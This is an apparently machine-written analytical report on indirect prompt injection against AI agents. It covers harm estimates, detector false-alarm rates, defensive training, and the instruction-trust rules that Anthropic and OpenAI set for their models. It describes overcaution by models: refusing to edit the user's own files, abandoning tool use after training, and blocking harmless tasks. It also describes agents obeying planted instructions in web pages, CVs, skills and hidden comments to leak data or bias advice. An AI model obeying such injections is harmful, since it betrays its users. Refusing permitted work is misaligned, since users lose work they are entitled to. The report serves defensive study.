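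The Axios and LiteLLM takeovers of March 2026 exploited only trust in code. The Axios attack gave an outsider control of victims' machines. The published download counts don't separate agents from people, so they don't show how many agents installed the malware.

Other cases show that harm was possible, but not that anyone suffered it. Cross describes EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. Injected text could make Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything. In the test of llms.txt files described earlier, real machines ran packages that researchers had published under unclaimed names. The machines' owners lost nothing only because the researchers meant no harm.

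The AI Now Institute showed that when people use an agent to check whether outside code is safe, text planted in that code can make the agent act against its user. Even reading the code therefore exposes the user to attack, at least when the agent can also run commands.

### Expected harm for one task

The expected harm of a task is

expected harm = m × s × L

where m is the average number of hostile instructions the agent meets, s is the probability that it obeys one, and L is the loss when it does.

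In the example of 100 random pages, m is 100 divided by eight million, or 0.0000125. If s is GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% and L is the invented $10,000, the average loss per task is $0.0036, about a third of a cent. A service that runs 1,000 such tasks a day would lose about $1,300 a year on average. It would lose nothing in most years and $10,000 about once every eight years.

The next table changes one factor at a time.

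| Change | Expected loss per task | Compared with the first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.0036 | 1 |
| The agent obeys 0.1% of attacks, like Fable 5.1 | $0.0001 | 1/29 |
| The agent obeys 80%, like Opus 4.6 in a browser without safeguards | $0.10 | 28 times |
| A theft costs $1 million | $0.36 | 100 times |
| The web search found only one harmful injection in 100 | $0.36 | 100 times |
| The agent reads 100 items sent to a project attacked as often as Gemini CLI | $12 | 3,300 times |

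The success rate varies about 800-fold between the best and worst models in the table, but an operator knows which model it uses and can test it. The operator can also estimate the possible loss by listing the accounts, files and money the agent can reach, which is more useful than relying on a published average. Cross quotes an IBM figure of $5.89 million for the average breach through prompt injection, which would raise the estimate to about $2 per task, but a small shop probably doesn't have that much to lose.

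Exposure is harder to estimate because it depends on what strangers write, where they put it, and how much of it the searches missed. The $12 is only an illustration, since the Gemini CLI rate is based on three attacks, but it shows that an agent reading messages from strangers needs its own measurement.

Multiplying averages also assumes that the three factors are unrelated, but attackers have a strong incentive to target the tasks where they can gain the most. Suppose one task in ten gives the agent access to $100,000 and the others give it access to nothing. The average possible loss is $10,000, as before. But if the same number of attacks all hit the valuable tasks, the expected harm is ten times higher. The concentration of GitHub attacks in the projects of a few large technology companies suggests that attackers do favor valuable targets.

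For ordinary web research, the estimated cost is still tiny compared with the value of the work. Even if the true cost were 100 times higher, an agent that saved its user a dollar by reading those pages would be well worth using. But the same agent could cost more than it saves if it were sorting messages for a well-known project.

### Answers the user has no reason to question

A user normally sees only an agent's final answer, and is likely to accept the result as legitimate if that answer looks normal. The competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) therefore required its 464 participants to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the answer.

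An attacker who wants to change the agent's answer may not need it to take any other action. A shopping agent that obeys a planted instruction can recommend the wrong product in a paragraph that seems sensible. To notice the change, the user would have to know what the agent would have recommended otherwise, and they usually have no other answer to compare.

The loss from a biased answer is often small at first, but it can repeat. Counting injections that manipulate reputations raises the upper bound for harmful pages to about 1.2 per million. Suppose an agent reads 100 random pages, obeys 2.87% of such injections, and overpays by $50 each time it obeys. The expected loss is about 0.02 cents, a twentieth of the estimate for theft. If the agent remembers the recommendation and repeats it for 20 purchases, the loss rises to $1,000 and the expected loss is about the same as for theft.

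Memory makes this kind of repetition realistic. The "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft found contain instructions for an assistant to remember a company as a trusted source, so a single click could affect advice on later questions. The financial skill that Unit 42 found on ClawHub could also affect later advice, without using memory, because it fetched its author's list of products each time it ran. In both cases, the user would keep receiving plausible advice that harmed them.

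Such attacks are more likely in hiring than on random web pages. At the 1% rate cited earlier for CVs, an agent that screens 100 applications and obeys 2.87% of injections would distort about one hiring round in 35, and a weaker model would distort far more. Because an injected CV competes with honest ones, the attack also harms applicants who have no relationship with the agent and cannot see how it ranked them.

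Losses from biased advice rarely appear in incident reports. People notice when their cryptocurrency disappears, but an employer who interviews the second-best candidate doesn't know that anything went wrong. The shortage of reported cases is therefore reasonable evidence that large thefts through agents are uncommon, but very weak evidence about how common biased advice is.

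## What does too much suspicion cost?

Suppose a detector catches every web page that contains a prompt injection and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless pages. An agent that quit whenever the detector flagged a page would abandon almost one in ten tasks that require reading 100 pages, even though fewer than one in 1,000 such tasks involves an injection.

Real detectors differ widely in how often they block harmless tasks. In one test, a popular detector would have blocked 69% of them, while another would have blocked none and was also much better at catching attacks. Suspicion can also come from the model itself, when it ignores a helpful instruction or refuses to edit its user's files.

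### How many alarms are right

Precision, the share of flagged items that are hostile, depends on three numbers. As before, p is the share of all items that are hostile, d is the share of hostile items that the detector catches, and f is its false-positive rate:

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The numerator is the share of all items that are hostile and flagged, and the denominator adds the share that are harmless and flagged. For the detector just described, p is 0.000008 (eight injected pages in a million), d is 1 and f is 0.001, so precision is 0.000008 divided by about 0.001008, or 0.8%.

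Only fewer false alarms can improve this result, because the detector already catches every hostile page. For half of its alarms to be right, it would have to flag no more than about eight harmless pages in a million.

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) makes this argument about systems that watch computers for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy without considering how rare attacks are. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits such a system's usefulness.

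The same detector would be far more useful on material where attacks are common:

| Material | Estimated share that is hostile | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, counting only seriously harmful injections | At most 1 in 8 million | 0.01% |
| Web pages, counting any injection | 8 in a million | 0.8% |
| Issues sent to a project attacked as often as Gemini CLI | 1 in 2,400 | 29% |
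| ClawHub skills, end of May | 1 in 327 | 75% |
| CVs | 1 in 100 | 91% |

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the agent does next. In the earlier example of an agent that reads 100 random pages with access to a $10,000 key, theft cost the user an average of about a third of a cent per task. If a false alarm stops the task, and a stopped task costs the user $1 (an invented amount), false alarms cost about 9.5 cents per task, or 26 times the loss the detector prevents. If the agent only skips the flagged page and reads on, the user might lose a cent's worth of information per false alarm. The average cost then falls to a tenth of a cent per task, and the detector is worth having if it is cheap to run.

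For an agent that sorts messages for a project like Gemini CLI, the expected loss was $12 per task. Even stopping the task at every alarm would cost much less.

### Evaluations with too many attacks

Published test results can hide the problem of false alarms. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs of hijacking in an agent's tool-call record. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

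Many evaluations report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives each session a score and flags those above a threshold. The curve plots the share of attacks the detector catches against the share of harmless sessions it flags, at each threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless session. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Because each comparison is between one attack and one harmless session, AUROC stays the same however rare attacks become.

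One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues built had an AUROC of 0.879. It caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of harmless ones. About half of the sessions in the test set were attacks, so about 80% of its alarms were right. If only 2% of sessions were attacks, 7.6% of its alarms would be right. A security team that checked 1,000 sessions would then receive about 203 alarms, of which 15 would be real, and would miss five of the 20 attacks. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, 0.4% of the alarms would be right.

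Precision also depends on what kind of harmless sessions the detector screens. This detector flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of those the benchmark's creators had designed to look suspicious. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they all looked suspicious.

A near-perfect score can be misleading too. A detector that read the full text of each session reached an AUROC of 0.999 and flagged no harmless sessions in the test. But it had learned quirks of the program that generated the sessions, such as how often the number 2026 appeared. On sessions from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection, it scored 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

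Meta's AlignmentCheck performed best on AgentDojo among the detectors that had not been trained on it. It is a prompt that has a language model judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. With Llama 3.3 70B as the model, it flagged 17% of harmless sessions, for a precision of 9.6% at an attack rate of 2%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged only 4%, which raised precision to 32%. The stronger model did not help on the other benchmark, where precision was 7.3% with Llama and 5.4% with Claude.

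### Harmless text about attacks

False alarms affect some users more than others. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven detectors on prompts that included harmless ones about security, system prompts and similar topics. The most accurate detector had an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test prompts. F1 combines precision with the share of attacks caught, and its maximum is 1. The detector flagged 1.2% of the ordinary harmless prompts. By the formula above, about 90% of its alarms would be right if one prompt in ten were an attack, but only about 7% if one in 1,000 were.

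The same detector flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts on those topics from public collections. Among thresholds that kept the F1 score above 0.95, the best still flagged 23% of these prompts, because the detector scored many of them as high as real attacks.

Vocabulary seems to cause many of the false alarms. For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple set of keyword rules, which caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test but flagged 23% of a larger set of harmless prompts about security. Training the detectors on more harmless examples almost eliminated false alarms on prompts the researchers had written themselves, but most false alarms on prompts from public collections remained.

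Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so the 31% isn't an estimate for ordinary use. Such text would be rare for a bakery's customer service agent but routine for an agent that maintains security software. Most of the first matches in Google's web scan were also false alarms, triggered by harmless discussions of prompt injection.

On GitHub, false alarms can also interrupt legitimate work between agents. Nakibly and Babo's AI classifier labeled 1,019 hidden texts as attacks, but only 32 were real attacks. Another 101 were messages that projects had written for their own agents in a commanding tone that resembled an attack.

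An operator could avoid classifying hidden comments by deleting them all before the agent reads anything. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 GitHub attacks against five models, one small model carried out 19% of them, and no model carried out any once the comments were deleted. But deleting the comments would also have removed 1,519 messages that projects use to coordinate their own agents, about 35 for every attack. It would also have removed requests such as one from the OpenHands projects, which tells agents to leave a section of each proposed change for a person to fill in. Without this request, an agent may fill in the section itself.

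### The blocked password confirmation

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured how often detectors would stop an agent that is not under attack. AgentDojo has 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat, with the correct tool calls for each. Liu ran those calls without an AI model or any injections, which produced 339 tool outputs that were certain to be harmless, and then screened the outputs with fifteen detectors.

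In one task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns "Password updated." PIGuard, one of the detectors, gave this message the highest possible injection score. If the agent's software drops flagged outputs, the agent gets no confirmation that the password has changed, and the task fails.

Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of the task's outputs, so errors add up over a task. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of outputs but blocked 59.8% of tasks. Liu repeated the test on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The table shows eight of the fifteen detectors. Its last two columns give the share of injections each detector caught when Liu set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless outputs.

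| Detector | Harmless tasks blocked, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks blocked, τ-bench | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 97.9% | 99.6% | 23.4% | 18.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 80.3% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 20.9% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 53.6% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 67.7% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
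| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 1.6% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

An operator can reduce both missed injections and wrongly blocked tasks by changing detectors, because the detectors that blocked the most tasks were not safer. Horizon-Labs blocked no AgentDojo tasks and caught 82.2% of the injections, while ProtectAI v2 blocked more than two thirds of the tasks and caught almost no injections when its false alarm rate was held to 1%.

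Horizon-Labs would not quite achieve both of its AgentDojo results at once, because Liu counted blocked tasks at each detector's default threshold. An average AgentDojo task has 3.5 tool outputs, so flagging 1% of outputs would block about 3.5% of tasks, which is still far less than 69%.

Most of the differences come from the kind of text each detector was trained on. Horizon-Labs was trained on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, and Liu found no attacks from the benchmarks in that training data. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web passages and 1.2% of email passages, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs. These outputs often consist of field names and values, which a detector trained on ordinary prose can mistake for attacks. When Liu removed the field names, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before.

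Operators who choose a detector from published scores can easily pick the wrong one. PIGuard had the best score on a third benchmark, BIPIA, catching 95.1% of injections. But its developers had trained it on 1,116 examples from BIPIA, and it caught only 2.1% of the injections in AgentDojo.

Good results on tool outputs don't guarantee good results on web pages either. Horizon-Labs flagged 1.1% of ordinary passages from READMEs, emails and educational web pages. If errors were independent, an agent that read 100 such passages per task would get a false alarm in about two thirds of its tasks. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2, one of Meta's detectors, flagged 0.1% of the same passages, which would give the same agent a false alarm in about one task in ten.

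The detection rates would probably be lower in real use. Liu used fixed attacks from public benchmarks, and an attacker who studies a particular detector can write text that it misses. Such an attacker doesn't change how often the detector flags harmless text, so Liu's figures for blocked tasks are more reliable than those for attacks caught. However, the tool outputs were simulated, and real ones may be messier.

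### Tasks that need a stranger's instruction

Harmless outputs like a password confirmation contain no instructions, so a good detector can let them through without difficult judgments. The decision is harder when the agent needs to follow something it reads, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks, each with at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent must follow to finish the task. Most earlier tests didn't measure how much ignoring such instructions hurts performance. In AgentDojo, only six of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads, so a defense that ignores all outside instructions can seem to do almost no harm.

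The researchers tried ten defenses. The table shows results for six of them with GPT-4o as the agent's model. The middle column gives tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Defense | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 27% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text | 55% | 28% |
| DRIFT, which limits changes to an initial plan | 30% | 1% |
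| PIGuard | 10% | 2% |
| ProtectAI | 0% | 1% |
| CaMeL, which fixes the plan in advance | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads anything from outside. Text on a web page can't add a step to the program, which stops attacks but also prevents the agent from logging in when a page asks it to. CaMeL's perfect score against attacks on this benchmark means little, because the agent also completed none of the user's tasks.

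Even when Prompt Guard 2 correctly detects an attack, it can prevent the agent from finishing the user's task. Task completion fell from 60% to 21% when the researchers added attacks, because the software discards a whole tool output if the detector finds an injection in it. The discarded output often contained information the agent needed. Removing only the hostile passage would have preserved more of the user's work.

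These results overstate the average harm from suspicion because every task depended on an outside instruction. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask failed the test. A deployed agent could ask its user about an unexpected step, though users tire of frequent questions. Stronger models may also do better than GPT-4o, although the researchers report that newer ones such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not solve the problem.

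### When training makes a model too cautious

Developers can also train a model to resist injections without a separate detector. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested several small models with and without such training on the 97 AgentDojo tasks, adding phrases that resemble attacks to about 30% of the tool outputs. The phrases asked for nothing harmful, so a sensible agent should have continued with the task.

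| Model | Defensive training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 1.0% |

SecAlign training cut the number of tasks Mistral completed from 49 to one. In nearly half of the tasks, both SecAlign models refused to use their tools at the first step, before they had read any outside text. The training had therefore damaged their ability to act at all, as well as making them more cautious about outside text.

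This caution did not make the models safer in a separate test of 289 difficult attacks. Llama 3 refused 83% of them before SecAlign training and 27% after. After training, it refused a quarter of harmless technical passages, such as advice on overriding a timeout setting, none of which it had refused before.

Meta's version of SecAlign lost only about one percentage point, although the comparison is with a slightly older Llama model. The loss therefore seems to depend on how developers do the training. All of these models are small and old by current standards, so the figures are weak evidence of how today's best models would fare.

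Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found another side effect in a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's SecAlign: it warned users about fewer attacks than the original Llama model did. When asked to summarize emails containing injections and warn the user about suspicious content, SecAlign warned about only 54.6% of the injections, compared with 89.8% for Llama. Neither model carried out any of the injected instructions.

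The training also failed to teach the model when to hold back. The trained model resisted text that looked like an attack but was more likely than the original to act on a polite suggestion. In the earlier experiment, where business emails invited an automatic reply but the user wanted only a summary, the original model wrongly sent a reply about half the time, and the trained model did so 85.1% of the time.

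### Files and tool messages that models ignore

Recent models sometimes distrust material that belongs to their own user. *1GC-7RC* (April 2026), a benchmark that gives agents machine learning research tasks, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 occasionally mistook the files in its own workspace for untrusted third-party code, said the code needed a security review, and refused to edit it. Those runs typically ended without any change to the program the agent was supposed to improve.

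The researchers don't say how often this happened. To solve the problem, they told every agent that the files belonged to it and that it should ignore internal reminders suggesting otherwise. That instruction may be reasonable in a closed test, but it would be dangerous in a project that contains strangers' code. Too much suspicion can therefore lead operators to turn off warnings they will later need.

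A model can also disregard an honest message from a tool. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed the relevant Wikipedia passages from a search index, then asked agents 557 questions that the index could no longer answer. Normally, the search tool returned irrelevant passages. In the main experiment, it instead reported that it had found nothing reliable and that the index might not contain the answer.

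When a message told them to answer "unknown" if they had no evidence, two open models, Qwen3 8B and 32B, almost always said they didn't know. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 hardly changed their behavior, declining to answer 3.2% of the time with the message and 1.4% without it. The Claude models answered from memory, and were right about 39% of the time and wrong or evasive about 43%. They declined 17.3% of the time when the same instruction came from the system prompt, where an operator gives its directions.

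This may reflect the models' confidence in their own knowledge more than any distrust of the tool. Answering from memory also often gave the user a correct answer. But a user who wanted answers supported by the company's documents would get unsupported ones and would not see the tool's warning.

Where an instruction appears can matter as much as its content. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports that coding agents refused every time to install an unfamiliar package recommended by an error message, but trusted similar directions in a project's own files. Refusing was correct in that test because the project already had the code it needed. But genuine error messages often recommend the right package, and an agent that rejected every such recommendation would have to find each missing package some other way.

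### Rules that forbid what the user asked for

Some of these problems come from how operators word their rules. A common defense puts markers around outside text and tells the model never to act on instructions between them. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) points out that this rule would also stop an agent from doing a task its user had delegated, such as carrying out the steps in a file. The researchers instead told the agent not to follow instructions in tool output unless the user had explicitly asked it to. When this worked, the agent explained that the extra request had come from the file and asked whether the user wanted it done, which delayed the user by a few seconds but didn't block the task.

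Allowing exceptions brings back some of the danger. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) describes a defense that marks outside text as data inside the model. All the attacks that still succeeded against it came when a developer had told the model to follow the steps in a document, and the model followed the attacker's steps too. An operator who grants permission for a whole document therefore needs to know who can edit it.

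A user may also need an agent to believe a claim that could be false. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Rejecting every such claim would deny refunds to employees who have real approval, but accepting every one would let anyone get a refund by lying. The researchers argue that no fixed rule can avoid both errors, because an attacker can always describe a situation in which the request would be proper.

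Their argument assumes that the agent has to decide without further evidence. It can often get some, for example by looking up the approval in the company's records or asking the department head. Being suspicious then adds one message and a short delay, and the employee still gets the refund.

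## What do AI developers tell their models to trust?

Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models that instructions in web pages, documents and tool outputs have no authority of their own. A model should act on such an instruction only when doing so helps carry out what its principals asked for. Some cases therefore don't require the model to estimate risk. For example, an email can't authorize a payment, however honest its sender is. But when a task depends on a stranger's instructions, the model also has to judge whether they are safe. Both companies give advice on making that judgment, but neither includes a probability.

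### Anthropic: information, not commands

Askell and colleagues describe three kinds of principal for Claude: Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users of those products. Tool results, documents and search results are a separate category, called conversational inputs. Claude should treat any instruction in them as information, not as a command.

If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not carry them out directly, but it should take them into account when deciding how to act on the user's own request. For example, Claude should mention the sender's demands if the user asks what the email is about, and it has a reason to act on them if the user asks it to do what the email requests.

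Whether Claude should believe an input is a separate matter. It may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and it should be skeptical of unreliable websites. This advice works well for tools that report their own results, such as a program that runs tests and lists the failures, but less well for tools that pass on other people's text. The error-monitoring service in the shop example is well established, but outsiders can write the reports it delivers, so its reputation is little evidence that a particular report is true.

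Claude can also divide a task among other instances of itself, called subagents. The Claude that assigns the work acts as the subagents' operator or user, so they should follow its instructions. The reports they send back are conversational inputs. If a subagent copies a prompt injection from a page into its report, the injection has no more authority there than it had on the page. Otherwise, a stranger's text could gain authority by passing through one careless agent.

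Anthropic also tells Claude to doubt unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If part of a user's message claims to come from the operator, Claude should normally trust that part only as much as it trusts the user. It can be less wary when the text asks for more caution. If an operator allows swearing and a doubtful message forbids it, Claude can stop swearing, since it would do that for any user who asked. An agent could reason the same way about a README that warns against running a script with administrator rights, because obeying a false warning usually does little harm.

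### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by their source. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level instructions, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override. Tool outputs, file attachments, images and quoted text have no authority.

A principal can change that default by delegating authority to a text, sometimes implicitly. When a user asks a coding assistant to add a feature, OpenAI expects the assistant to follow the project's README, its AGENTS.md file (a common name for a project's instruction file for coding agents) and relevant comments in the code. OpenAI added this clarification in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, following the tool output has to match what the user wants and avoid unintended side effects.

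Delegation can also cover only part of a text. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's customer service model receives a customer's communication preferences in quotation marks. The shop has told the model to use them for style and ignore anything that would change the substance of its answers. The customer has asked the model to end every reply with a thank-you and to grant any shipping discount they request. The model should add the thank-you but refuse the customer's request for free shipping.

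Often the user has not made clear how far the delegation goes. OpenAI gives the model four options for instructions in tool outputs:

| The instruction | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Clearly has nothing to do with the task | Ignore it |
| Is clearly intended and low risk | Follow it |
| Might be intended but could have serious side effects | Ask the user |
| Anything else | Make a best guess and state the assumption prominently in the final answer |

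OpenAI tells its models to decide how much to trust a text by considering which tool call produced it and how much the user probably knows about it and controls it. The company considers an AGENTS.md file in the current project more trustworthy than a file called stuff.txt in a downloads folder, and tells models not to trust a random web page at all.

OpenAI's rule gives a random web page no trust because the user has neither chosen nor seen its instructions. The rule doesn't rank sources by how often they are hostile. By the measured rates, a random web page is far less likely to be hostile than a skill from ClawHub, which people install on purpose.

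These details come from the October 2025 version, which OpenAI has since revised, most recently on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganization around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an earlier one and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The new version lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk, whereas the 2025 version mentioned it only as an example of how a model might come to pursue the wrong goal.

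The rule about limiting side effects has moved from the root level to the user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this change. It may make little practical difference, since users could already agree with the model on which side effects were acceptable.

### When the model should ask first

Two of OpenAI's 2025 examples deal with instructions that seem to have a user's authority but may come from an attacker.

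In the first, an employee asks the model to follow the updated security procedures on the company's internal wiki. Someone has tampered with the page, which now includes directions to turn off two-factor authentication and give administrator access to outside accounts. The employee did delegate authority to this page, so the rule about untrusted text isn't enough to decide this case. The directions are suspicious because an IT department would be unlikely to want either change. The model should explain what it found and ask the employee to confirm before it changes anything.

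In the second, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for an email summarizing it. The pasted text ends with an instruction to search the user's email for "SSN" (Social Security number) and forward any matches to an outside address. The user didn't put the article in quotation marks, so the instruction looks like part of the request. The assistant should work out where the pasted text probably begins and ends, write the summary, and ask whether the user meant the last line. It should forward nothing unless the user asks again.

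OpenAI concludes from such cases that, in general, a model should lean toward asking the user before taking any potentially harmful action when the origin of an instruction is unclear. In the second example, asking barely inconveniences the user, because the model has already finished the summary when it asks.

Sometimes the model doesn't need to decide whether to trust a source, because it can do the task more safely without it. In a third example, a user wants to know whether they qualify for a tax credit, and a web page offers instant verification through a link that would contain the user's Social Security number and income. Whether or not the page is a scam, the assistant should keep searching and answer from official sources.

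The right answer in all three examples is fairly obvious, which limits how much they can teach a model. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, called this the biggest general flaw in OpenAI's examples, and Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about many of the new ones. A harder example would be a wiki page that tells staff to install a remote support program from an outside company's site, because IT departments and attackers both make such requests all the time.

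An agent could ask about every installation, but its user would soon start approving them without reading. OpenAI warns that people asked to confirm trivial actions could start confirming everything automatically. The model therefore has to decide which requests to ask the user about, and these examples don't help it much.

### What followed the instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy*, a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues, popularized the idea of ranking messages by their source. It proposed that models should trust each message according to its role, so that a developer's system message outranks a user's message, which outranks a tool's output. OpenAI's chain of command is a more detailed version of this hierarchy, and Meta expects its Muse Spark model to follow the hierarchy as well.

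A ranking determines which instruction a model should follow when two conflict. It helps less when an agent finds a useful instruction in a file and its user has given no conflicting order. OpenAI has since added rules for such agents. In September 2025, it told models to stay within the scope of action the user has agreed to and to prefer reversible actions. It added the guidance on implicit delegation a month later.

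Training has changed too. In July 2026, OpenAI described training an automated attacker and making its other models more resistant to prompt injection through self-play, in which AI models improve by competing with each other. Such training is necessary because a model can learn the ranking and still misidentify whose words it is reading, as Ye and colleagues found.

Both companies acknowledge that their models may not always behave as described. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec usually describes behavior up to three months ahead of the present, and that training can accidentally teach a model something that conflicts with it. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

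Microsoft (2025) advises developers on enforcing similar distinctions with software. It recommends carefully written system prompts and marking outside text with Spotlighting. For developers who use its agent framework, Microsoft also offers FIDES, a system that labels each piece of content by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. When a tool combines several inputs, its output gets the most restrictive of their labels. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person for approval. A model that has read an untrusted page can still summarize it, but the software can stop the model from using a sensitive tool afterward, whether or not the page has fooled it.

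### Four instructions under both sets of rules

The table applies Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules to four common kinds of instruction. The email appears twice because the answer depends on what the user asked for.

| Instruction | What the rules about authority settle | What the model still has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A README's setup steps, when the user wants the program running | The steps can guide the setup | Whether each command and package is safe |
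| A project instruction file written by a stranger | It can set working habits for that project | Whether the user knows what is in it, and whether any rule is harmful |
| An email asking for a payment, when the user wants a summary | The agent should not pay | Nothing, as far as paying is concerned |
| The same email, when the user wants today's invoices paid | The agent can pay genuine invoices | Whether this invoice is genuine |
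| A page the user said to follow | The agent can act on the page's instructions | Whether someone has tampered with the page |

Both companies' rules let an agent follow the README, but for different reasons. OpenAI treats a coding request as implicit permission to follow the file, while Anthropic treats the steps as information about how to do what the user asked. Neither rule separates an ordinary setup step from the fake prerequisites in the ClawHub campaign, because both kinds of step are relevant to the setup the user wants. OpenAI allows the model to follow a step that is clearly intended and "low risk", so the model has to judge the risk of each command. The rates of hostile content in packages and skills, along with the break-even threshold, can help the model decide.

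The project instruction file is harder to classify. A stranger wrote it, so it counts as a document, but Claude Code delivers it as a user message with a notice to obey it. Askell and colleagues count a document that a user shares as a conversational input, so the file doesn't gain a user's authority just by being in a user message. The notice is probably best understood as delegation for a limited purpose. The agent can follow the file's instructions about which tests to run, but a line about uploading the user's access keys has nothing to do with that purpose.

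OpenAI's question about the user's knowledge and control helps more with this case. If the user's own team wrote the file, the user probably knows what it contains and can change it. If the user downloaded the project this morning, they have probably never opened the file, though it may have the same name and format. An agent that looks only at the filename would treat the two files alike.

If the user wants only a summary of the email, the base rate is irrelevant, because nobody with authority over the money has asked the agent to pay. Once the user asks the agent to pay the day's invoices, the email becomes evidence about how much to pay and to which account. A forged invoice contains those details too, and the fraudster has the same role in the conversation as an honest supplier, so the agent has to tell them apart in some other way, for example by comparing the account number with the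 one on earlier invoices.

Rules about authority protect the user least when the user has told the model to follow a page, because an attacker's instructions on that page then have the user's permission. The attacks that got past the *Semantic Overlays* defense relied on the same kind of permission. The companies' rules still let a model refuse some of the page's instructions. In OpenAI's wiki example, the employee wanted to improve the team's security, so the request doesn't cover turning off two-factor authentication.

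### Fixed rules or judgment?

The main argument for a fixed rule is that an attacker can't easily get a model to abandon it. If a model weighs every argument it reads, anyone who can publish a web page can try to change what it does. OpenAI therefore tells its models not to let lower-ranked text influence how they interpret higher-ranked rules. This covers plain commands, moral appeals such as a claim that thousands of people will die, and clever arguments about what the rules mean.

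OpenAI gives other reasons for explicit rules. A model rarely knows the user's full situation or which other safeguards are in place, and a rule can make up for that missing information. Published rules also let outsiders tell whether a surprising action was a mistake or what the company intended.

But a rule about who has authority doesn't specify what a request authorizes. An attacker who can't give the agent orders can still write something that looks like a normal part of the task, as the fake prerequisites did. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument against fixed rules also applies here. A rule strict enough to prevent such attacks would make the agent ignore all outside instructions, and agents with defenses that strict failed tasks that required following those instructions.

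Those failures are the best argument for judgment. Askell and colleagues generally prefer it to rules because people writing rules often fail to anticipate a situation, and a model that follows rules rigidly can do harm. They also worry that training a model on a narrow rule can change its character. A model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone mentions their feelings, even when that doesn't help, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. A similar side effect may explain why the small models stopped using their tools after training against prompt injection, though that study didn't test this explanation.

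Relying on a model's judgment is risky because attackers try to mislead it. An employee who misjudges an email harms one company, but a flaw in a widely used model's judgment can affect all of its users, and attackers can test different wordings until they find it. Askell and colleagues accept part of this objection. They think clear rules make the most sense when mistakes would do great harm, when a model's judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would reward manipulation. An instruction from a stranger to move money or reveal a password meets all three conditions.

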